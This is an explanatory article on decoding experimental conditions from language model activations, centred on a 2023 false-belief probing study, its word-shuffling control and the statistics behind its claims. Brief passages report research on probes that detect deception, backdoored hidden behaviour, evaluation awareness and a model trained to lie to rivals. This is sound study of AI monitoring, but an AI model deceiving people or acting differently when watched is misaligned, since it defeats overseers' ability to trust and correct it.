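# Decoding task conditions from language model activations, and the word-shuffling control

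## What it means to decode a condition from activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To predict the next word, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers often study what information these numbers hold with a method called probing or decoding. They give the model two kinds of text, such as stories in which a character's belief is true and stories in which it is false, and record the activations. They then train a simple classifier to predict from the activations which kind of story the model received. Success on new stories suggests that the model distinguishes true beliefs from false ones, but the classifier could also succeed if one kind of story contained a word that the other lacked. One check is to shuffle the words of every story and measure again. A shuffled story keeps its vocabulary but loses most of its sense, so a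 classifier that relied on the sense should do worse.

Belinkov (2021), in the standard review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work from 2015 that predicted words' grammatical and semantic properties from a fixed list of numbers for each word. Belinkov also notes that early researchers interpreted their scores freely, taking a high score as proof that a network stores a property and a low score as proof that it does not.

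A trial is one text that the experimenters give the model, and its condition is the experimental category the text belongs to, such as true belief or false belief.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe each layer as adding two updates to the list at every token. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each token separately. After layer ℓ the list at a token is therefore a running total:

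h_ℓ = h_0 + (the attention and feed-forward updates of layers 1 to ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token, so a 100-token story produces about 13 million activations.

At layer 0 the activations for the word "ball" are the same in every text. After attention, they also depend on the words that came before. The activations at the last token of a story can therefore carry information about the whole story, so many experimenters measure there.

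### The steps of decoding

Decoding starts with labelled trials. To detect the concept of ambition, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, had another model write 11,854 short texts in pairs. Both texts in a pair follow the same sentence pattern, but only one expresses ambition. The experimenters then run the model being studied on each trial, without changing it, and save its activations at a chosen layer and at chosen tokens, called the read-out tokens. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both the last token alone and the average over all tokens. Either way, each trial becomes one list of numbers, h, with a label C that is 1 for one condition and 0 for the other.

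Next comes the probe, the classifier that predicts C from h. It is usually a logistic regression:

p(C = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The list w holds one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. The function σ turns this sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training trials as well as possible. Because the probe uses a weighted sum, it can decode the condition only if the two groups of activations lie mostly on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

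The last step is to test the probe on held-out trials, which were not used in training. Decoding accuracy is the share of these trials whose condition the probe identifies correctly. With two equally frequent conditions, guessing yields 50%. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, accuracy at the last token was close to 50% at layer 0, where the probe's input is a single word's embedding. It was 81% at layer 1 and 92% at layer 32.

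How experimenters split trials into training and test sets also matters. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) decoded whether a character in a story acted intentionally, or could have foreseen the harm. They trained on seven of the eight scenario types in their constructed stories and tested on the eighth, so that repeated plots could not inflate the accuracy. They averaged the accuracy over the two classes, which keeps chance at 50% even when one class is rarer.

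Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative case, so it does not require a cut-off between "yes" and "no". An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Values far below 0.5 are also informative. A probe with an AUROC of 0.01 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would give 0.99.

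### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a probe gets every held-out trial right. What has the experimenter learned about the model? Less than it seems, for a reason that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Activations are a fixed function of the text. Run the same model on the same text twice and the same numbers come out, so nothing about the condition can be in the activations that was not already in the text. Write X for the text, h(X) for its activations, and I(C; X) for the mutual information between condition and text, which measures in bits how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the condition. Then, for a fixed model,

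I(C; h(X)) ≤ I(C; X)

Because the text determines the activations, text and activations together contain exactly as much information about C as the text alone. The activations alone cannot contain more than the two together, so they cannot contain more than the text. If no two texts share the same activations, the activations contain as much information about C as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that this is nearly always so when one keeps the activations of all tokens. A single read-out token or an average may lose some information.

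When two conditions are equally frequent, identifying the condition takes one bit of information. If a probe identifies it with 90% accuracy, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it, and if the probe is perfect, they contain the whole bit. But the experimenters already knew that the text contained the whole bit, because they wrote each story to be either a true-belief or a false-belief story, and anyone who reads one can tell which it is.

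The processing inside the model can still change how easy the information is to extract. For example, a weighted sum of activations might separate true from false beliefs even though a weighted sum of raw letter codes would hardly do so. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation of probing, but point out that nobody had a rigorous measure of ease. They also estimated how much information BERT, an early transformer, carries about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared it with fixed word embeddings that ignore context. Knowing the word is mostly enough to identify its part of speech, and BERT carried more information than the embeddings in only five of the languages.

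That result points to the main difficulty with decoding. Training pushes a probe to use any feature of the activations that predicts the label, and the easiest feature to find may have little to do with the condition the experimenters meant to decode.

### Surface cues and meaning

A surface cue is a feature that predicts the condition without any understanding of the text. It can be a word that occurs mostly in one condition, or a layout feature such as a line break, a question mark or a fixed phrase at the end. Length can also be a cue, because a false-belief story often needs an extra sentence in which a character leaves the room. As a working definition, meaning is what depends on how the words combine. "Mia wakes before Leo moves the ball" and "Leo moves the ball before Mia wakes" contain the same seven words, but Mia is awake for the move only in the first.

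The six trials below show how a decoder can rely on a cue. In each, the first person named has put an object away, and the second person moves it.

| True belief | False belief |
|---|---|
| Mia watches while Leo moves the ball. | Mia sleeps while Leo moves the ball. |
| Omar watches while Ana moves the keys. | Omar sleeps while Ana moves the keys. |
| Ruth watches while Ben moves the letter. | Ruth sleeps while Ben moves the letter. |

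The names, objects, length and layout are the same on both sides, but the presence or absence of the word "sleeps" always identifies the condition. Let s be 1 if a sentence contains "sleeps" and 0 if it does not, and take the rule p(false belief) = σ(6s − 3). It gives 0.95 for each sentence on the right and 0.05 for each on the left, so accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. Training on the Mia and Omar sentences and testing on the Ruth sentences gives the same result, because "sleeps" marks false belief in both sets. The rule's failure shows up only on a different kind of sentence, such as "The cat sleeps while Mia watches Leo move the ball", which also scores 0.95 even though Mia knows where the ball is.

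A probe can apply this rule if the activations encode whether "sleeps" occurred, and the averaged embeddings at layer 0 already do. The probe would therefore score perfectly here whether the model represents the story's events or only which words appear in it.

Real data sets have the same weakness even when their makers try to prevent it. Abdelwahab and colleagues matched the sentence patterns within each pair so that incidental differences wouldn't reveal the label. Yet a probe still reached 87% for ambition using averaged embeddings from layer 0, before the model had combined any words. They compare this to a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs. On these short texts, later processing raised accuracy by only a few points, to the low nineties. On stories of 32 sentences, averages no longer tracked where ambition appeared, but activations at single tokens did.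 The same study found that accuracy fell to about 50% when the training labels were random. That is a useful check against a probe that succeeds by memorising, but it can't rule out surface cues, because random labels break every link between the condition and the text, including its link to the telltale words.

Cues to the condition can also appear in the text without anyone planting them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models that had followed a hint to an answer and were then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. The probes did better when the transcript kept the model's written reasoning. That reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive transcripts but only 60–74% of the honest ones, and *Telling FIBS* notes that part of the gain may come from detecting those mentions.

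### Decodable, represented, used

"The model represents false belief" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

A condition is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations of held-out trials better than chance. Decoding accuracy measures only this. A low score doesn't prove that the activations lack information about the condition, because a linear probe can miss it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

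A stronger claim is that the model represents the condition itself. For this to be true, some pattern in the activations must track the condition even when the words, length and layout change. Accuracy on a data set where condition and cue always coincide cannot establish this, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials may have learned either one. More ally trials cannot show which it learned, a problem Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

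The two labels differ on rival trials. For a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, which shows that a probe's name can be a poor guide to what it measures. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't mean the model had erased the true bit. These probes had about twice as many training examples, and they may have picked up a retained copy of the bit, since the prompt states it outright.

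Then there is the claim that the model uses the information, that is, that its output depends on it. Activations can carry leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer draws on. Testing for use takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues explain, experimenters delete from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov reports that when Elazar and colleagues did this with parts of speech and other grammatical properties, high probing accuracy did not always go with a large drop in performance. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), relations between a concept and its parent category were often reasonably decodable in the model Qwen3 14B, but shifting the activations along the directions found had only a weak effect on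 its predictions. The opposite finding also occurs: Yu and colleagues pushed activations along their probes' directions, and the models' judgments of blame and responsibility moved as psychological theory predicts. An intervention without effect is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

A model can use a direction in its activations even if that direction encodes a word rather than the meaning of the condition. If a model answers questions about Mia by checking for the word "sleeps", deleting the probe's direction will make its answers worse, but the experimenters will have shown only that the model uses a lexical cue.

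Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite a probe that recognised when a model's hidden harmful behaviour had been triggered, with an AUROC above 99%. Such a probe can use any cue that will still be present when the alarm is needed. Claims about what a model believes or intends need more evidence than a high score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the input, explained 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes. The paper concludes that such probes capture the intent to deceive rather than superficial content. But an instruction to be dishonest also differs from an honest one in its wording, so the figure fits either explanation.

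Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Position*. They ran two existing deception probes on honest texts that looked deceptive: sarcasm, wrong answers given openly as a game, an actor rehearsing a liar's line, and a translator rendering one. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. Gupta and colleagues urge similar caution about claims that a model recognised it was being evaluated, which they would treat as hypotheses that need independent evidence. A probe for evaluation awareness may instead be detecting how test questions are worded.

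## The false-belief experiment and its shuffled stories

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task. In one version, Tom sees a jar on the table and leaves, and then somebody moves the jar to the cupboard. Participants must say where Tom thinks the jar is. The right answer is the table, so anyone who gives the jar's real location gets it wrong. In 2023 three researchers in Boston gave stories like this to language models and decoded from the activations whether the character's belief was true or false. They then shuffled the words of each story and decoded again. They took most of their design from an earlier experiment on human neurons.

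### The recordings from human neurons

In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded 212 neurons in eleven patients who were awake during brain surgery for tremor and other movement disorders. The neurons were in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that imaging studies had linked to social reasoning. Each patient heard a story lasting about eight seconds, then a question lasting about two. The main analysis used only the neurons' firing during the question, when the patient had to consider a character's belief.

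For each neuron, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80% of the trials and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this 200 times with new random splits. To estimate chance accuracy, they did the same with the condition labels shuffled across trials, a control called label permutation. For 49 neurons, the classifier distinguished true-belief from false-belief trials better than chance. About five neurons would pass the researchers' threshold by chance alone. Decoding from the 49 neurons together was 78% accurate, but the researchers had already selected those neurons because their activity distinguished the conditions.

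Several controls tested whether these neurons were responding to something simpler than belief. One used stories about a photograph of the jar on the table. The photograph goes out of date when somebody moves the jar, just as Tom's belief does, but the question is no longer about anyone's belief. Only 11 of the 49 neurons also distinguished outdated photographs from accurate ones, and a classifier trained on the belief trials scored 50% on the photograph trials. In other stories, Tom watched the move through a window, so his belief was true even though the jar had moved. Accuracy on these stories was 77%. Fourteen healthy volunteers who heard the questions without the stories picked the right answer 52% of the time, so the questions alone did not reveal the answers. The study included no shuffled stories.

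### The same task for language models

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, treated each activation as the counterpart of a neuron. They tested sixteen models from four families that anyone could download in July 2023: Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2. They classed the six models with at least 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as large. The other ten had 7 billion or fewer.

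The experiment used 76 trials in 38 pairs, each with one true-belief and one false-belief story. In one pair, Ned and "you" photograph an apple on a tree, and the two stories differ in what happens while the photo develops. The table shows this difference and an excerpt from the shuffled version of each story.

| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | "Ned leaves and is unaware that a wind blows the apple to ground" | "you and Ned see a strong wind blow the apple on the ground" |
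| Shuffled | "Ned leaves tree. apple on is unaware a photo blows and develops, ground." | "and take and photo a ground. strong a wind of see a photo" |

The same question follows all four: "Where does Ned believe the apple is?"

The paper gives the stories' length as 81 to 191 words, averaging 125, but these numbers look like character counts. One printed story has exactly 81 characters but only 17 words, and both stories about Ned have 29 words. A 125-word story would also not fit into the eight seconds that the human version took on average.

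The design removes cues that would let a probe predict the label without any information about belief. Every scenario appears once in each condition, so a probe cannot infer the label from a story's topic. Jamali and colleagues also edited the stories so that both members of a pair had the same number of words, which removes length as a cue and places the question at roughly the same position in both trials.

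The read-out tokens were those of the question alone. For each trial and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over these tokens, which gave the probe one list of numbers per trial. At layer 0, the two trials of a pair have essentially the same list because they share the same question. Any difference in a later layer must have come from the story, through the attention modules. The probe never received the activations at the story's own words, but attention can pass information about those words to the question tokens, such as the fact that "unaware" occurred earlier.

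The probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Training minimised

C × (sum of the prediction errors on the training trials) + ½ ‖w‖², with C = 1

where w is the list of weights and the errors are measured by cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Some such restraint is useful here. With thousands of activations and only about 57 training trials, a linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Only the accuracy on held-out trials is informative.

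The researchers trained on 75% of the trials and tested on 25%, keeping both stories of a pair in the same set. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend this for all linked records, such as scans of both eyes of one patient, because a classifier may otherwise recognise the patient. Recognising the patient usually inflates accuracy, since both eyes often have the same diagnosis. But the two stories about Ned have opposite labels, so a probe that had learned the label of one and recognised the scenario in the other would get the second one wrong. Splitting pairs between the training and test sets could therefore have pushed accuracy below its proper value.

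Jamali and colleagues repeated the split 100 times and averaged the results, which reduced the influence of any one lucky or unlucky split. They also averaged each model's accuracy over all its layers. This prevented them from picking the best layer after seeing the results, but it included early layers, where the question tokens have received little information about the story.

The paired stories still differ in vocabulary. The two stories about Ned share 23 of their 29 words, but the remaining six include "unaware" and "leaves" in one story and "see" in the other. In another printed pair, a mother puts something into a jewelry box, and her son "wasn't looking" in one version and "sees it" in the other. A probe could rely on these words, as it could on "sleeps" in the earlier example, and the shuffled stories test for that.

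A third printed pair has a different weakness. Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter, and either it falls to the floor or nobody touches it, so the conditions also differ in whether anything changed while he was away. The stories about photographs and about Tom at the window dealt with this problem in the human experiment, but the 2023 decoding analysis had no equivalent of either.

### Results with intact and shuffled stories

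With intact stories, decoding accuracy averaged 75% for the large models and 67% for the smaller ones. The best model, Falcon-40b, reached 81%. The researchers then shuffled the words within each story, left the question unchanged, and repeated the whole procedure, including training the probes. Average accuracy across all models fell to 55%, and accuracy for the large models fell by an average of 19 percentage points. This drop does not necessarily show that the models represent belief, because shuffling also destroys much else in the stories.

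Jamali and colleagues used the shuffled stories in two other analyses. In one, they tested each dimension of the activations separately, a dimension being a single position in the list of numbers at each token. They compared the dimension's 38 true-belief values with its 38 false-belief values using a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. In layer 25 of Falcon-40b, 6.3% of the dimensions differed between conditions at the 0.05 level, and none did from the input up to layer 8. In each model's best layer, the share of dimensions that differed averaged 3.9% for large models and 0.6% for smaller ones.

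These percentages are hard to interpret. If all 76 trials were independent, about 5% of the dimensions would pass the test by luck, which is more than the large models' average of 3.9%. But the two trials of a pair share a question and most of a story, so their activations are similar, and a test that ignores this pairing tends to pass fewer than 5% by luck. The exact rate is difficult to calculate, so the shuffled stories serve as the comparison instead. Shuffling significantly lowered the percentage in the large models (p = 0.002) but not in the smaller ones (p = 0.16). This is evidence that word order has a real effect in the large models, but it does not make their 3.9% comparable with the 23% of human neurons.

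The researchers also analyzed the models' answers. They rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences, such as "Ned believes that the apple is on the", and checked whether the model gave "tree" or "ground" the higher probability. On average, the models answered 68% of questions about true beliefs correctly and 70% of questions about the actual state of the world. For false beliefs the average was 52%, with a range from 26% to 69%. A score of 26% means the model usually named the object's real location. Average accuracy was 47% without the stories and 55% with shuffled stories.

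So the questions alone did not reveal the answers, and good performance on true beliefs and facts depended on more than the words in the story. The control is less informative for false beliefs, because the average score with intact stories was already close to 50%. Only the larger models did better, and their scores come from just 38 trials each. The top score of 69%, from LLaMA-33b, is 2.3 standard errors above chance. If sixteen models guessed independently, the best would score about 64% on average.

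### What 76 trials can support

How far from 50% must a decoding accuracy be before it means anything? Suppose that a probe only guesses, and that its guesses on the n test trials are independent. The standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is then

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For n = 76, the standard error is 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Here n is the total number of trials, because nearly every trial appears in the test set at least once over 100 splits. Guessing will usually produce a score within two standard errors of chance, between about 39% and 61%.

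The 55% for shuffled stories is 0.9 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so for a single model the two can't be distinguished. On intact stories, the 75% for the large models is 4.4 standard errors above chance, and the 67% for the smaller ones is 3.0. The intact stories clearly contained something to decode, but it is much less certain that any of it remained after shuffling. The vocabulary alone may reveal part of the condition, since a probe with a true accuracy of 60% on shuffled stories could easily score 55% on 76 trials. A score of 55% would be two standard errors above chance with about 400 trials.

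The fall in accuracy has a larger standard error than either accuracy alone, because both are uncertain. At 75% the standard error is 5.0 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(5.0² + 5.7²) = 7.6 points. A fall from 75% to 55% is 2.6 standard errors, which is good evidence but not overwhelming. A fall from 67% to 55% is only 1.5 standard errors. Averaging over several models makes these figures somewhat more precise, but all sixteen models received the same 38 scenarios, so if those scenarios are unusual, every model's score is affected.

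The pairing makes the calculation less exact. If a probe tends to get both trials of a pair right or both wrong, the sample is effectively closer to 38 observations than 76, and the standard error near chance can rise to 8.1 points. If a probe instead responds mainly to the scenario, it gives both trials the same label and gets one right and one wrong in every pair, so its accuracy stays very close to 50%. Jamali and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred. Even with the larger standard error, 75% would be 3.1 standard errors above chance.

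### Overlapping splits and the reported p-value

Jamali and colleagues compared intact and shuffled stories with a t-test and report p < 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if shuffling had no effect. They do not state what counted as one observation in the test, but a simple argument shows that this p-value is too small for the data.

For any one model, if shuffling made no difference, the intact and shuffled scores in each of the 38 pairs could just as well have been swapped. That gives 2³⁸, or about 270 billion, equally likely arrangements, so even the most extreme one would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹². Treating the sixteen models as the observations would not produce anything near 10⁻¹¹⁰ either. The test must have used many more scores, most likely from the 100 splits, the many layers, or both.

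Scores from repeated splits are not independent, because the splits share trials. Each split puts about 57 of the 76 trials in the training set and 19 in the test set, so two random splits share, on average, about 43 training trials and five test trials. A few unusually easy stories will therefore raise the accuracy in many splits. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 short segments from 30 people are still only 30 independent units when the aim is to predict results for new people. In the false-belief experiment the independent unit is the pair, so there are 38 independent units however many splits the researchers use.

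Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give a formula that shows the size of the problem. Let σ² be the variance of the accuracy from one split, K the number of splits, and τ the covariance between the accuracies from two splits, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of the average accuracy is

σ² / K + τ × (K − 1) / K

If the splits were independent, τ would be zero and the variance would approach zero as K grew. With overlapping splits, the second term remains. A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of trials in the test set, which is one quarter here.

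For a test set of 19 trials, σ is about 11.5 points near chance. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 1.15 points for the average of 100 independent splits. With the approximation for τ, the standard error is

11.5 × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 5.8 points

The standard error of 5.8 points is five times as large as the 1.15 points, and almost the same as the 5.7 points for testing each of the 76 trials once. The choice between 1.15 and 5.8 points changes the conclusion even for the shuffled stories. With a standard error of 1.15 points, their 55% accuracy would be more than four standard errors above chance, and the researchers would have had to conclude that the condition was still decodable. With 5.8 points, it is less than one standard error above chance.

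The approximation is rough, and Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting often helps more than it predicts. In some of their experiments, 20 splits gave as much precision as a test set more than ten times as large, while the approximation allows for at most a fivefold gain. The true standard error may therefore be smaller than 5.8 points, but more splits cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 38 pairs.

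The approximation goes back to Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who used it to correct the t-test for this situation. The ordinary test estimates the variance of the average as s²/K, where s² is the variance among the K scores. The corrected test uses

s² × (1/K + n_test / n_train)

With 100 splits and a test set one third the size of the training set, the corrected standard error is 5.9 times the ordinary one. In simulations, Nadeau and Bengio set both tests to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected one stayed close to 10%. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) still uses the correction, applying it to classifiers for Parkinson's disease.

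The drop that Jamali and colleagues report for the large models is still credible, but the data don't support the near-certainty that a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁰ suggests.

### Decoding as a test of causation

Decoding cannot show whether the activations' response to the two conditions has a causal relationship with the models' performance, though Jamali and colleagues introduce it in their methods for that purpose. A probe only reads the activations, and an intervention is needed to show that a model uses them.

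In the researchers' own results, the smaller models answered false-belief questions at chance level or below, yet probes decoded the condition from their activations with 67% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about the condition that the models did not use to answer correctly. The researchers also used different questions for decoding and scoring. They decoded activations from "Where does Ned believe the apple is?" but scored the models on how they completed an unfinished sentence.

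The researchers also conclude that activations in the dimensions that responded to belief appear to predict the model's performance on the task. In these dimensions, the average difference between conditions was 0.60 standard deviations in trials that the probe decoded correctly and 0.25 in trials that it got wrong. But the probe makes its decision from the activations, so it will be right more often where they differ more. Jamali and colleagues made a more informative comparison in the human experiment. They decoded belief from the neurons with 72% accuracy when the patients answered correctly and 56% when they answered incorrectly.

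Models with more responsive dimensions answered false-belief questions better. However, these were mostly the larger models, which are better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show whether the responsive dimensions themselves contributed.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested for causation by intervening on the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. They gave it a story followed by a sentence that stated a belief, for example that a milk pitcher contains oat milk. Their probes predicted whether the sentence was true from the main character's point of view and whether it was true to an all-knowing observer. The stories differed in whether the character "sees" or "does not see" somebody swap the milk. The label could not be predicted from this wording alone, because each story appeared with one sentence that matched the character's view and one that contradicted it.

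Decoding the character's view from most attention heads, the parallel units in an attention module, was no more accurate than guessing, but decoding it from a group of heads in the middle layers was more than 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations along the direction for sentences that are true for the character but false for the observer. The model's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. A shift in a random direction left false-belief accuracy at 33%. These results are evidence that activations along the first direction affect the answers.

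### Later work on current models

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) list the 2023 result among the findings in favour of theory of mind in language models, but write only that one could take it as "suggestive evidence" of relevant representations. They also warn that a model can pass such tests for the wrong reasons. For example, it may predict that a character will look for her fork in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

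Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, with its decoding and shuffled stories, on current models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) comes closest. It extends another 2023 study, in which Trott and colleagues compared a single OpenAI model with people on false-belief stories, to 41 openly available models, but it examines the models' behaviour and does not decode their activations. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable with model size and with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions. That evidence agrees with the difference between large and small models in the 2023 experiment, but it does not test how the probes perform when the words are shuffled.

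Newer experiments tend to build their controls into the stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) randomizes the order of the clauses, so a model cannot succeed by repeating the last colour it read. The false-belief stories also mention two colours, so the model cannot succeed by copying the only one available. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% on a version with one colour, where copying is enough, but 28% on the version with two.

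The most recent of these studies, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), is directly relevant to what the 2023 probes may have decoded. Sahin, Webb and Frankland used Qwen2.5-14B and, for some analyses, Gemma-2-27B. They ran a model on two matched texts, copied the output of one attention head from the first run into the second, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed. Doing this for every head showed which ones affect the answer.

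There were three kinds of text. In the belief stories, a character does or does not see an object move. In the photograph stories, someone takes a photograph before or after the move. In the short Python programs, a variable keeps an old value or follows an update. In Qwen, mostly the same attention heads mattered in all three. Across all heads, the effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph stories and at 0.90 with those in the programs.

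Sahin and colleagues then took the average difference between the two conditions in one kind of text and added it to the heads' outputs in another. Differences from the photograph stories shifted the answers to belief questions slightly more than differences from the belief stories did. Differences from the programs had about three quarters of the effect. The programs contain no words such as "sees" or "unaware", so the shared signal cannot come only from that vocabulary. It seems to mark that some record, whether a belief, a photograph or a stored value, no longer matches the current state of things. Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to belief, and their stories all follow a few simple templates.

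This result differs from the human recordings, in which a classifier trained on beliefs scored 50% on photographs. It also suggests that the 2023 accuracies could reflect a general signal for outdated information rather than one for false beliefs. The stories about Ned and Charles would activate either signal equally well, and shuffling the words would disrupt both.

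## How to shuffle an input

In the false-belief experiment, the researchers shuffled the words of each story, left the question unchanged, and trained new probes on the shuffled stories. They could also have shuffled whole sentences or single tokens, shuffled the question too, or tested the original probes on the shuffled stories. Each choice affects what a change in accuracy means. Researchers also use similar names for procedures that leave the words of a trial unchanged, or that change how a model is trained.

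### Label permutation

Word permutation changes the texts and keeps the labels. Label permutation, which Jamali and colleagues used to estimate chance accuracy for the human neurons, keeps the texts and shuffles the labels. Experimenters train and test a probe on shuffled labels many times, for example 999. If k of the 999 accuracies are at least as high as the accuracy with the real labels, then

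p = (k + 1) / 1000

Every repetition uses the same splits as the real analysis, so this p-value already accounts for the small number of trials and the overlap between splits.

The random labels should follow the same design as the real ones. Each scenario in the false-belief experiment had one story per condition, so a suitable permutation swaps the two labels within each pair with probability one half. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to larger groups. Its probes predict whether activations from one point in a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early points succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes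 still had a higher AUROC than the control probes, by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect more than position.

Label permutation cannot expose a telltale word, but word permutation can, because it leaves each word with its condition.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Suppose it has to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out, it could simply learn that "walk" goes with "verb", without drawing on anything the model has computed about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how far a probe can get like this. They gave every distinct word in their corpus a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs,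 and would then have it in every sentence. They trained one probe on the real tags and another of the same type on the random ones, and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Because "dog" has the same random label in the training and test sentences, memorising labels can raise accuracy on the control task far above chance, which is not possible with label permutation.

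Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which can learn non-linear rules, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, although the second could memorise far more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

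A probe that relies on a lexical cue can be highly selective, because the rule that "sleeps" means false belief is much easier to learn than thousands of random labels. Barez and colleagues say high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property, but that conclusion is too strong when the inputs contain such cues.

Low selectivity is also open to doubt. Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere, so the best solution is a pure lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that activations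 cannot contain information about random labels, since activations identify the word and the word determines the label.

Control tasks suit labels assigned to individual words. When each trial has one label and occurs only once, nothing the probe memorises in training reappears in the test set, so the control task becomes an ordinary label permutation.

### Models trained on shuffled text

In word permutation, the model is trained on ordinary text and given shuffled text only during the experiment. Other researchers train a model on shuffled text to find out what word order contributes during training. In 2021 Sinha and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. After further training on each task, the versions trained on shuffled text did almost as well as the ordinary one on GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

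These models had learned more about word order than one might expect. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of two words to predict which came first in an ordinary sentence. With 2,000 training examples, its accuracy was 82% for the ordinary RoBERTa, 66% for the one trained on shuffled sentences, and 50% for one trained without any information about positions.

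One reason was that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before the tokenizer split them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Even shuffling after tokenization left a weak trace of word order, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

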